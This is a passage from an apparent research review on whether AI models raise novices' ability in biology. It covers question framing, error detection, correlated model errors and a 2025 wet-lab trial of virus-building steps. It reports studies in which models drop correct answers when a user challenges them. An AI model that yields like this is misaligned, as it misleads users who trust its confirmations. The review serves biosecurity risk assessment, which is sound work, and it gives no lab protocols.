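To see where the users' errors arose, the researchers looked at questions that a model answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts but that a user of the same model got wrong.

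| What the model told the user | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

With GPT-4o, the right answer was missing from almost two thirds of these failed conversations. The model could answer the question but didn't when the user asked it, so these were mostly failures of framing. In the other 36%, the user saw the right answer but submitted a different one, which is a failure of interpretation. The split is approximate because the researchers used another copy of GPT-4o to classify the conversations.

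Users often asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out information that a mathematics problem needs to have a definite answer. Only 34% of all conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user passes on the question almost word for word, the model answers, and the user submits that answer.

The users in ChatBench had the complete question in front of them, so they did not need to know which details mattered. Some may have been saving effort, since a correct answer earned a bonus of only ten cents. ChatBench is therefore better evidence of what people type than of what they can type. A novice in a laboratory may try harder, but has no complete question to copy.

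A user's own wording can also help. Some users got the right answer to questions that GPT-4o, working alone, answered correctly less than 10% of the time. In about half of those conversations, the model had given them the right answer, so their wording seems to have drawn out answers that the standard wording rarely did. Such gains were more common with Llama, the weaker model. Accuracy with Llama was higher in conversation than alone on 44% of the questions and lower on 39%. With GPT-4o, it was higher on 15% and lower on 57%.

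### Knowing what to ask next

Participants in these two studies had to answer a single question, whereas in a longer project someone has to decide after each result what to investigate next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested this kind of decision for the company Gamow Labs in *LabBench*, which is a different test from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. They tested AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools, and no novices took part.

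Each of its 20 tasks comes from the records of a real laboratory. The agent receives the information available when the laboratory had to make a decision, and must commit to a next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the marking criteria. Across the five agents tested, the pass rate was 47% on criteria that required identifying what something was, but 21% on those that required choosing or ranking.

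Reilly and colleagues then returned to five central decisions that no agent had got right and added a one-sentence hint to each task. Each hint pointed the agent to evidence it already had, without giving the answer. With these hints, GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in all five cases, and its score on the tasks rose by 5 to 55 points. In one task, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. The hint for that task was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander."

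The model evidently had the knowledge but needed a hint to use it. The people who wrote the hints knew the answers, so they knew what the agent had overlooked. A novice would have to guess, and the difficulty of guessing probably depends on the hint. The hint about causes and bystanders contains no biology, and a careful economist might have thought of it. Another hint was to judge a measurement by its whole distribution, after all five agents had judged it by the peak. Someone who has read many such measurements is more likely to think of that.

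Five tasks with one hinted run each also provide little evidence. To show how much of the gain came from the content of the hints, Reilly and colleagues would need to repeat the runs and compare each hint with an uninformative sentence of the same length. Gamow Labs offers to produce such tasks for other companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents still need them.

### Whether better models can repair poor questions

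If models already have the knowledge, better ones might make framing unnecessary by inferring what the user left out or asking for it.

Some recent results support this view. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on medical cases presented in two formats. The examination format forced the model to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first, while the other format was a more natural message. The models judged the urgency correctly in 63.6% of cases in the examination format and in 70.1% with natural messages. So everyday language is not an obstacle in itself, and for these models an examination score could even be too low. But a naturally worded message can still contain every important fact, so the comparison shows little about what happens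 when one is missing.

Models answer less accurately when a question leaves out necessary facts. The title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) is an example of such a question, because the answer depends on which championship is meant. Leading models did worse on these questions than on complete ones, and they improved when the researchers added the missing context while keeping the correct answer the same. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models answered pairs of questions, one complete and one without the words that identified its subject. In the 469 pairs where a model answered both versions, it was right only on the complete version in 97 and only on the incomplete version in 20, a net loss in accuracy of about 16 percentage points when the words were missing.

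That loss covers only the cases in which the model answered. The five models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions, and their rates were similar. They answered the remaining two thirds or so, even though the questions lacked their subject.

Wen and colleagues studied deep research agents, which might be expected to cope better with incomplete questions. These agents search the web and scientific papers over many steps before writing a long report with citations. To find out what people leave out of their questions, the team collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers and compared their first questions with the final versions they reached after seeing answers. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final version contained something new. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked a limit such as a period, place or population, and 37% lacked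 a technical term.

They then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks. One edit replaced the name of a class of drugs with "pain relievers". For most of the agents and benchmarks, removing limits or technical terms significantly reduced how well the reports covered the complete question. The citations remained as accurate as before, so a novice could check every reference and not notice that the report answered a slightly different question.

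The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on, and in three of the four conditions the reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that did not. The agents that scored highest on the complete questions generally lost the most points on the least complete ones. This resembles the ChatBench result for GPT-4o and is partly to be expected, since an agent with a higher score has more to lose, but it still casts some doubt on the idea that capability alone will solve the problem. The test was strict, though, because it marked every report against the complete question, so an agent lost points even when the shortened question had several reasonable readings.

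Asking the user would avoid such guesses. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) examined whether models do this at the start of a medical conversation. In July 2026 they sent short, misspelled messages from four invented patients to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the 12 contained at least three questions relevant to urgency, so these models do ask questions, but often in the same message as the advice, and a patient who feels ill may stop reading before reaching them.

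One patient reported vomiting and suggested food poisoning. Later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, a potential emergency. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medication in its first reply. When another patient's message began with "chest hurt", all three opened with emergency warnings and asked questions. The models were most careful when the patient already sounded alarmed, which does little to help someone who does not know the problem is serious.

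Hua and colleagues repeated the test with a short instruction telling the models to ask the most important questions before giving advice. The instruction contained no facts about the four cases. With it, none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice, and all 12 asked at least three relevant questions. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The instruction made the models ask questions before advising more reliably than it brought out the decisive fact. The test used only four hand-picked cases and one run for each model and condition, so it shows that this failure still occurs in 2026 but not how common it is.

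Researchers disagree about why models do not ask questions more often. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes this to training, which teaches a model to continue the text it has and to produce replies that people like, but not to detect what is missing. On this view, the model has enough knowledge to ask, and developers could fix the problem by rewarding questions.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found that having models ask more questions may not be enough. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when a conversation did not yet contain enough information for an answer. A simulated user supplied the missing facts on request. The probes worked fairly well, and success on the tasks came close to what perfect detection would have achieved. But across four open-weight models, the method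 did not reliably beat just letting the model answer. Kamiński and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to how models use a clarification once they have it. It is unclear whether the leading closed models have the same weakness. A later section covers a replay of laboratory novices' prompts on newer models, which bears more directly on biology.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, might need less guidance. In *Educating future engineers about LLMs*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) had 226 engineering students at Delft University of Technology write prompts to guide a robot through a simulated grid of obstacles. On the easiest task, 18.7% of the prompts produced a faultless plan with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is not a reasoning model, compared with 55.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is. The students also spelled out the route step by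 step in nearly half of their prompts to Flash-Lite but in fewer than a fifth of those to 2.5 Pro. Flash-Lite is also a lighter model, so reasoning may account for only part of the difference.

On harder tasks, guidance became useful again. The share of faultless plans from 2.5 Pro fell to 30.7% and then to 21.6%. Before the last task, the instructor had explained that hints and requests for self-checking could help. About 40% of the prompts for that task told the model to check its work, which requires no knowledge of the route. About 23% contained a strategic hint, for example that the path formed two spirals, which a student could give only after working out part of the solution. Strategic hints were weakly associated with fewer errors, while requests for self-checking had no significant association. The researchers tested dozens of such correlations, and the students who gave hints may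 have been better at the task anyway. Still, the pattern fits the distinction between prompting technique and knowledge of the problem. The system also gave the model the map and the rules automatically, so the students did not have to describe the situation, whereas a novice would.

Evidence from everyday use is much broader but harder to interpret. In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic analysed a million conversations. Claude estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt and each reply. The averages for prompts and replies correlated at 0.925 across countries and 0.928 across US states. Anthropic took this to suggest that how people prompt a model determines how effective it can be.

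The correlation does not establish that wording matters. A question about corporate tax tends to produce a sophisticated prompt and reply whoever asks it, so both averages will be higher wherever such questions are common. Claude also rated both sides of the conversation, and any bias in its ratings would probably affect both. A sophisticated reply is also not necessarily useful. By Claude's own assessment, 70% of conversations succeeded on tasks that required less than a high school education, compared with 66% on college-level tasks. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is better evidence, because they changed the wording of a question and compared the results with those for the original.

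People may also get better at prompting through practice. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed if the user had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 after further adjustments for the model, the type of use and the country. If experience with Claude caused this difference, users can learn to get better results without anyone teaching them the subject. But people who had poor results may have stopped using Claude, and those who stayed may know more about the subjects they ask about. An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching one group of novices how to write prompts and another the basics of the subject, then giving both groups the same model and problems.

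## Detecting errors and deciding when to trust an answer

A novice who has asked a good question still has to decide what to do with the answer. Part of this is *error detection*, the ability to tell a model's wrong answers from its right ones. It is separate from reliance, which is how much the person follows the model. A novice who cannot spot any errors will still do well by following a model that is usually right. Overruling the model too often can lead to bad results, even for a novice who spots many of its errors.

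### When following the model beats judging it

Each answer leads to one of four outcomes.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | The user is right too | Under-reliance: the user throws away a right answer |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance: the user adopts an error | The user avoids an error but still needs a right answer |

Suppose that each question has one right answer. Let m be the share of questions the model gets right, a the share of its right answers that the user accepts, and d the share of its wrong answers that the user rejects. Let c be the share of those rejected errors that the user manages to replace with the right answer. The user's accuracy is then

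m·a + (1 − m)·d·c,

while a user who accepts everything scores m. Judging the answers beats accepting them all only if

(1 − m)·d·c > m·(1 − a),

which means that the errors the user repairs must outnumber the right answers the user throws away.

That is a hard condition for a novice to meet. Suppose a novice rejects 60% of a model's errors and 15% of its right answers, and finds the right answer after a quarter of the justified rejections. If the model is right 80% of the time, the novice scores 71%, nine points less than by accepting every answer. If the model is right 95% of the time, the loss is more than 13 points. This novice's judgement helps only if the model is wrong more than half the time.

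The calculation treats a wrong answer as no worse than a missing one, as most tests do, but in a laboratory, acting on a wrong answer can waste weeks. If each error acted on cancels out the value of three right answers, and the novice stops after rejecting an answer, then accepting all 100 answers from the 80% model yields 80 − 60 = 20 units of value. The same novice using their own judgement accepts 68 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which yields 68 − 24 = 44. Error detection can therefore be very useful in practice even when it would lower a test score.

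### How well people spot a model's errors

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) directly measured how well people detect models' errors in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their first experiment, 122 Americans recruited online each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Some participants got multiple-choice questions from MMLU, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others got trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

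The researchers then took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and checked which had received the higher estimate. People rated the right answer higher in only 59% to 60% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers were higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs. The models' explanations evidently did not convey this information.

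People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The *calibration gap* is the difference between how well people's confidence matches the models' accuracy and how well the models' own confidence matches it. Longer explanations widened this gap because they made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Participants who had multiple-choice questions also chose an answer themselves, and they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time. The model's accuracy across all the questions was about 50%, so participants had some sense of which answers were doubtful but lacked the knowledge to correct them.

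The same limit appeared when Steyvers and colleagues had the models open their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure". To simulate a system whose phrases match the model's internal confidence, they kept only the responses in which the two agreed. With these responses, people were better at recognising doubtful answers, but their own answers were no more accurate, so d in the formula rose while c stayed low.

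These models are several generations old, and the participants relied on the explanation and what they already knew. A novice with hours to spare, several newer models and web access has far more ways to check an answer.

### Novices with the expert's question in hand

The biology study by Zhang and colleagues gave novices all of these advantages. It also gave them the test question, including the facts its expert author had selected, and they could paste it straight into a model. That removes most of the framing problem, but one participant complained that a model had looked only for the best answer when the task was to find every correct one.

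Ten people without a background in science or engineering took the six written tests over two months. Their own fields included English, film, psychology and communications. They alternated from task to task between using models and using only the internet, so the study partly compared each person's work under both conditions. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, worked on longer design and coding tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single task.

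Participants had up to 90 minutes per question on four of the written tests, four hours on Humanity's Last Exam and six on World-Class Biology. They had up to five hours for the coding tasks and 13 for Long-Form Virology, the longest task. Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

The study used the leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and added Claude Opus 4 halfway through. Participants could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web. The comparison group could search the web but had to avoid AI-written summaries.

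Novices did better with models on seven of the eight tests. This table gives the average percentage scores that Zhang and colleagues state as numbers.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.1 (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3 | 32.5 | 49.2 (best) |
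| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2 | – | 60.5 (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8 | – | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

The study's main result, 4.16, is an odds ratio, roughly equivalent to accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. From the same starting point, its 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to accuracy of about 12% to 27%, so even the low end would more than double the novices' success rate.

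#### How much of the models' ability reached the novices

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of the models' lead over unaided novices other novices gained by using them. On the pathogen test, the average model scored 30.7 points more than novices with only the internet, and novices with models scored 30.9 points more, so they gained all of the average model's lead. The best model is a fairer comparison, because novices could choose among several. If the best model had scored 50%, for example, they would have gained 78% of its lead.

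Unaided novices' scores are missing for molecular biology and LAB-Bench, but assuming they scored zero gives an upper limit on the share of the best model's lead that novices gained by using models. On molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3 points and the best model scored 49.2, so the limit is 51%. Any higher score for unaided novices would make the share smaller. For LAB-Bench, the limit is 70%.

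On the molecular biology test, therefore, about half of the best model's lead, and probably more, did not carry over to novices' scores, even though they had the full question. They would have roughly doubled their score by pasting the question into that model and copying its answer. But they could not know which model was best, and some of the loss must come from using weaker ones. The rest could come from how they phrased the question or from rejecting correct answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that under-reliance on the models is part of the explanation.

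#### Two tests that broke the pattern

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models outscored even the best model working alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a back-and-forth between person and model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. The evidence for that is thin, because the study used only 18 questions from this test, with one person on each. The novices' score of 27.8% matches five right answers out of 18, and the best model's 21.1% is close to four. A few participants also found the exact questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early. One answer found this way would account for most of the lead.

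Long-Form Virology was the only test on which models did not help. The internet-only group scored about five points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups had received the key research paper on the method they needed, so they had to understand one document rather than find the right literature. One internet-only participant felt that a model "wasn't as necessary" for this task as for others, because there was less information to retrieve. The result suggests that much of the help novices get from models is in finding the right source, and that models add little once novices have it. However, the result rests on about 15 people, and the scoring was less reliable because the participants' instructions accidentally left out one part of what the final subtask required.

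#### Confidence and deference

Novices were far too confident, whether they used models or only the internet. When they reported 100% confidence, those using models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those with only the internet. Models therefore improved calibration somewhat. But they also made people more confident at every stage, and reports of 90% to 100% confidence were much more common with models.

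Novices can be better calibrated with models and still make more confident mistakes, which are the ones they are least likely to check. Suppose novices were fully confident in 60 of every 100 answers they gave with models, and in 20 of every 100 they gave without them. At the error rates above, they would make 33 confident mistakes per 100 answers with models and 13 without them.

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, though they don't quantify the link. The formula predicts such a link whenever a model is much more accurate than its user. But the link could also arise if the models answered easy questions clearly, consistently and correctly, and people were more willing to accept those answers. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some novices to accept every answer a model gives.

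About 83% of participants tried to verify a model's output at some point, and about 52% were unsure which model to believe. These figures come from a language model's labels of participants' written notes, so they may not match what people actually did. The percentages are also consistent with a total of 77 people, but only 57 took part, so the analysis probably counted some people more than once.

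The labels don't measure error detection clearly. By one estimate, the share of responses in which a participant corrected a major error rose by 37 percentage points (interval 6 to 67) with access to models. That is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results, that only about 17% of those using models ever corrected a major error. The two analyses may cover different sets of responses, but neither is a good basis for saying how often novices caught the models' mistakes.

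All the written results depend on how the same ten people worked. Adding more questions makes the average for those ten more precise, but reveals little about how another ten would have done. Some participants had already worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they may have been unusually good at using them. Participants were self-described novices, and one internet-only participant's notes on LAB-Bench mention past wet-lab experience. Most were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat and perhaps little reason to spend a second hour checking an answer.

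### Asking the same model again

The easiest check is to ask the model whether it is sure. One participant in the biology study double-checked answers this way. It works only if models are more likely to change wrong answers than right ones.

*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) tested how ten models respond to challenges to their answers on four-option questions. When a model's first answer was right, the next message either expressed doubt, claimed that an authority disagreed, or proposed a specific wrong option. When the first answer was wrong, the message proposed the right one. These are the results for four of the models, in per cent.

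| Model | First answer right | Drops a right answer after a wrong suggestion | Adopts a right suggestion | Right at first and after all three challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3 | 4.7 | 59.0 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.9 | 19.4 | 82.2 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 8.3 | 79.9 | 64.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9 | 47.6 | 99.8 | 28.5 |

All four models accepted right suggestions much more often than wrong ones, so they would usually accept an expert's good correction. A novice is worse off. If a novice responded to every answer from Claude Sonnet 4 by suggesting one of the other three options at random, about 18% of all answers would change from right to wrong and only about 2% from wrong to right. Accuracy would fall from 93% to about 77%, and the novice would believe that the model had confirmed the suggestions it accepted.

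Expressing doubt about a model's answer avoids suggesting a wrong one, but the result is hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 kept its right answer through all three challenges only about 62% of the time, so a change of answer is weak evidence that the first one was wrong. A novice needs to know whether wrong answers change more often than right ones, but Nee and colleagues did not express doubt about wrong first answers, so their experiment cannot show this.

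Repeating the question without any challenge may reveal even less. The three small models that Nee and colleagues ran themselves gave the same answer three times in a row on more than 99% of questions, although their accuracy was between 65% and 79%. The researchers had turned off the random variation that ordinary chatbots have, so answers would vary more in normal use, but a model can still give the same wrong answer every time.

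A novice could ask the model how confident it is. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found in a preregistered study that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and were underconfident on the easiest ones. Stated confidence is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where a novice needs it most. Reasoning models gave more finely graded estimates, which may make their stated confidence more useful.

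The models tested by Nee and colleagues are older than today's leading ones and could reply only with a letter. In a real conversation, a model would give reasons for keeping or changing its answer. Those reasons would help anyone who could assess them, but the results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that novices may struggle to tell a weak argument from a sound one.

### Asking a second model

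A second model's answer can conflict with the first's without any suggestion from the user. In the biology study, one participant noticed that Claude and Gemini gave conflicting answers about whether a procedure would harm the cells, and consulted outside sources to resolve the question. Another participant, working on Humanity's Last Exam, reported not feeling stuck because the models mostly gave similar answers.

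Agreement between models is reassuring only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, which answered questions with up to ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

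An invented example shows how much correlated errors weaken a second opinion. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.285, the average that Nee and colleagues found among seven models, and that they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong. An answer they agree on is then right 93% of the time. The risk of error is more than three times as high as with independent errors, but still much lower than the 20% risk of trusting one model.

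The second model is better than most novices at flagging the first model's possible errors. In the example, the two models give different answers in about 74% of cases where the first is wrong and only 14% of cases where it is right. When their answers differ, one of them is right in about 87% of cases, but the novice has to work out which.

Adding more models and taking a vote helps less than one might expect. In the study by Nee and colleagues, at least one of the seven models was right on 99.8% of questions, but choosing the most common answer gave an accuracy of only 88.6%, below the best single model's 95.3%. They estimate how many independent models a group of N is worth as

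N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors. With seven models and a correlation of 0.285, the result is about 2.6.

Shared errors only partly explain why the vote did worse, because the group also included some weak models whose votes counted as much as the strongest model's. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a test of Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%.

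A novice can use benchmark scores to pick the model that scores highest in the relevant field and follow it when other models disagree. Nee and colleagues did slightly better by weighting each model's vote by its record on other questions, which raised accuracy to 96.2%. This method requires a set of similar questions with known answers, which a novice working on a new problem will rarely have.

Models may agree on wrong answers partly because some wrong answers are tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. They estimated how often two models would give the same wrong answer by chance, given each model's error rate and how attractive each question's wrong answers were to the other models. On average,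 the models still agreed more often than estimated. The cause hardly matters to a novice, who is equally misled whether two models chose the same wrong answer because it was tempting or because they had learned the same mistake.

The choice of the second model seems to matter. Tieman and Markou measured how differently two models write by testing how well a file-compression program could exploit patterns common to their replies. The most similar pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, scoring 0.167 on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum. The most different pairs scored 0.086, about half as much. Similarity in the meaning of two models' replies was a poor predictor of this agreement by comparison. A novice cannot run this analysis, but choosing models from different companies is a reasonable substitute, given what Kim and colleagues found.

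Asking one model to check another's answer is riskier than asking both models the question independently. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models because it accepts wrong answers it would have given too. It also marks down stronger models where they are right and it is wrong.

### Searching and trying things out

Sources written by people are less likely to repeat a model's mistakes, but a novice has to find and understand those sources. In the biology study, participants who had only the internet got few answers right, and one wrote that the available resources were "far too complex for me to understand".

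Checking an answer should be easier than finding one, because the model's reply supplies technical terms to search for and a definite claim to confirm. The internet-only scores therefore understate what novices can verify. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often a search exposed a model's error, so it is unclear how much easier checking is. A search can also mislead, because a novice who looks for support for a wrong answer may well find a page that seems to provide it, especially if the page describes slightly different conditions.

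Testing an answer requires less knowledge, provided that failure is visible. On the coding task about DNA fragments, participants with models scored 61 points higher than those without, the largest difference in the study. One reason may be that participants could program, so they could run the code a model wrote and report any problems to it. Being able to run the code cannot be enough, because both groups scored zero on another of the three coding tasks. A program can run without errors and still give a wrong result, in which case the user needs to know what a correct result would look like.

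## Acting on the answer: the 2025 laboratory trial

A novice who has asked a good question and accepted a right answer still has to act on it. In a laboratory, this means turning the answer into ordered steps, choosing materials, handling equipment, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Suppose the student with the blue food colouring gets correct advice from a model to dilute the strongest solution. The student still has to measure small volumes accurately, keep track of the containers, take a new reading and judge whether it fits. A mistake at any point could produce another odd reading, and the student might not know whether the advice or the dilution was wrong.

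A question-and-answer test doesn't score any of these actions, even when a question is about a failed experiment. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran, is the largest published test of whether novices can act on models' answers.

### Participants and rules

The trial ran from late June to late August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 adults from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About 81% were undergraduates. Half had backgrounds in biological subjects, so many had probably heard of the techniques in lectures but not tried them. The 127 people who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115 (the norm is 100), so they may have done better in the trial than typical members of the public would.

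Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all, with hourly pay and a completion bonus. They could use a fully equipped laboratory but received only safety training. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. Participants had to find a suitable method, work out which machines to use and pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They worked independently and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

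The researchers first gave all participants a four-hour course on using language models. It covered prompting, uploading images and documents, and guarding against invented answers, but included no examples from the laboratory tasks. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use both models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups therefore had the same training in using models.

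The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases. They could read discussion forums but could not post on them or email anyone for help. The researchers blocked all language models and the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added during the trial. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, so a poor result could not be due to those filters.

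Some of the rules made the trial unlike real life. Participants could use the study's computers only during sessions and were not supposed to study the topics at home, although a determined novice surely would. But they did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, either of which could stop a novice working alone.

### Blinding and pre-registration

Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Participants submitted samples under coded identities to two coordinators who had no part in the judging. Staff mixed samples from both groups into batches before assessing them, so that the time of delivery could not reveal a sample's group. The statisticians were also *blinded*, meaning that they did not know who had used models.

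Hong and colleagues *pre-registered* the trial, meaning they filed its plan with a registry before it began. This stops researchers from measuring many outcomes and then presenting the most striking one as the one they had planned to study. The team filed a more detailed statistical plan while the trial was running. They later lowered the standard for one task, virus production, to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to meet it. They made this change after the trial ended, which would normally be worrying, but before they knew which results belonged to which group.

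### The five tasks and the main result

Participants attempted five tasks:

- pipetting, or measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, or assembling pieces of DNA
- virus production, using a harmless virus
- RNA quantification, or measuring how much of a particular RNA a sample contains.

The middle three form the core sequence, which models the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

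| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |

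Only five of the 76 people with the internet alone and four of the 77 with models completed the core sequence. The P value of 0.759 means that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time. With so few completions, two more in the model group would have put it ahead.

The clearest difference was in cell culture, where the P value was just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. When Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025).

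That is some evidence that models helped with cell culture, but it is weaker than the P value suggests. Excluding people who dropped out or missed sessions can make two randomly assigned groups less alike, although here the groups lost almost equal numbers (13 with models and 12 without). The test was also one-sided, meaning it could detect only a benefit from models. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would roughly double the P value, to about 0.05. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the tests were independent and models had no effect on any task, at least one test would still give a P value of 0.025 or lower about 10% of the time.

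The results for single tasks are also harder to interpret than the primary result because participants chose how to divide their time. They could start virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, and RNA quantification became available only in the 23rd session. A group that completed cell culture sooner therefore had more time for other work.

### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues set the size of the trial using pilot simulations, which suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had 90% *statistical power*, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large if it existed.

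The simulations predicted that 53% of the internet group, who worked without a model, would succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. The predictions for the other two core tasks were far too high: 58.5% for molecular cloning and 42% for virus production, when only 18% and 12% succeeded.

Because so few people succeeded, the trial had much less power than planned. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The trial would probably have missed a near doubling of the success rate, so its null result does not show that models had no effect.

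The trial made a very large gain unlikely. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better, so the planned gain of 21.6 points is well outside it. The interval for the risk ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, is much less restrictive and includes the doubling that the researchers had planned for. The two results are consistent because doubling a very low success rate adds only a few points.

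### Pooling the five tasks

To get more information from the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, allowing tasks to differ in difficulty and participants to differ in ability. Including ability was sensible because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at molecular cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, only about two people in each group would have completed the core sequence.

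According to this analysis, people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The probability that models helped at all is about 86%. For the core tasks themselves, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

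The analysis is *post hoc*, meaning that the researchers had not planned it originally. They added it because completion rates were so low. That was a reasonable response to sparse data, and the four versions of the model they tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But researchers with different data might have chosen a different analysis, so a post hoc estimate is better for deciding what to test next than for confirming an effect. The interval also includes 1, which would mean no effect.

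A pooled estimate can also hide differences between tasks. More than three quarters of the successes in the trial came from pipetting and cell culture, so the pooled ratio of 1.42 is a poor guide to molecular cloning, where slightly fewer people succeeded with models than without.

### How far people got

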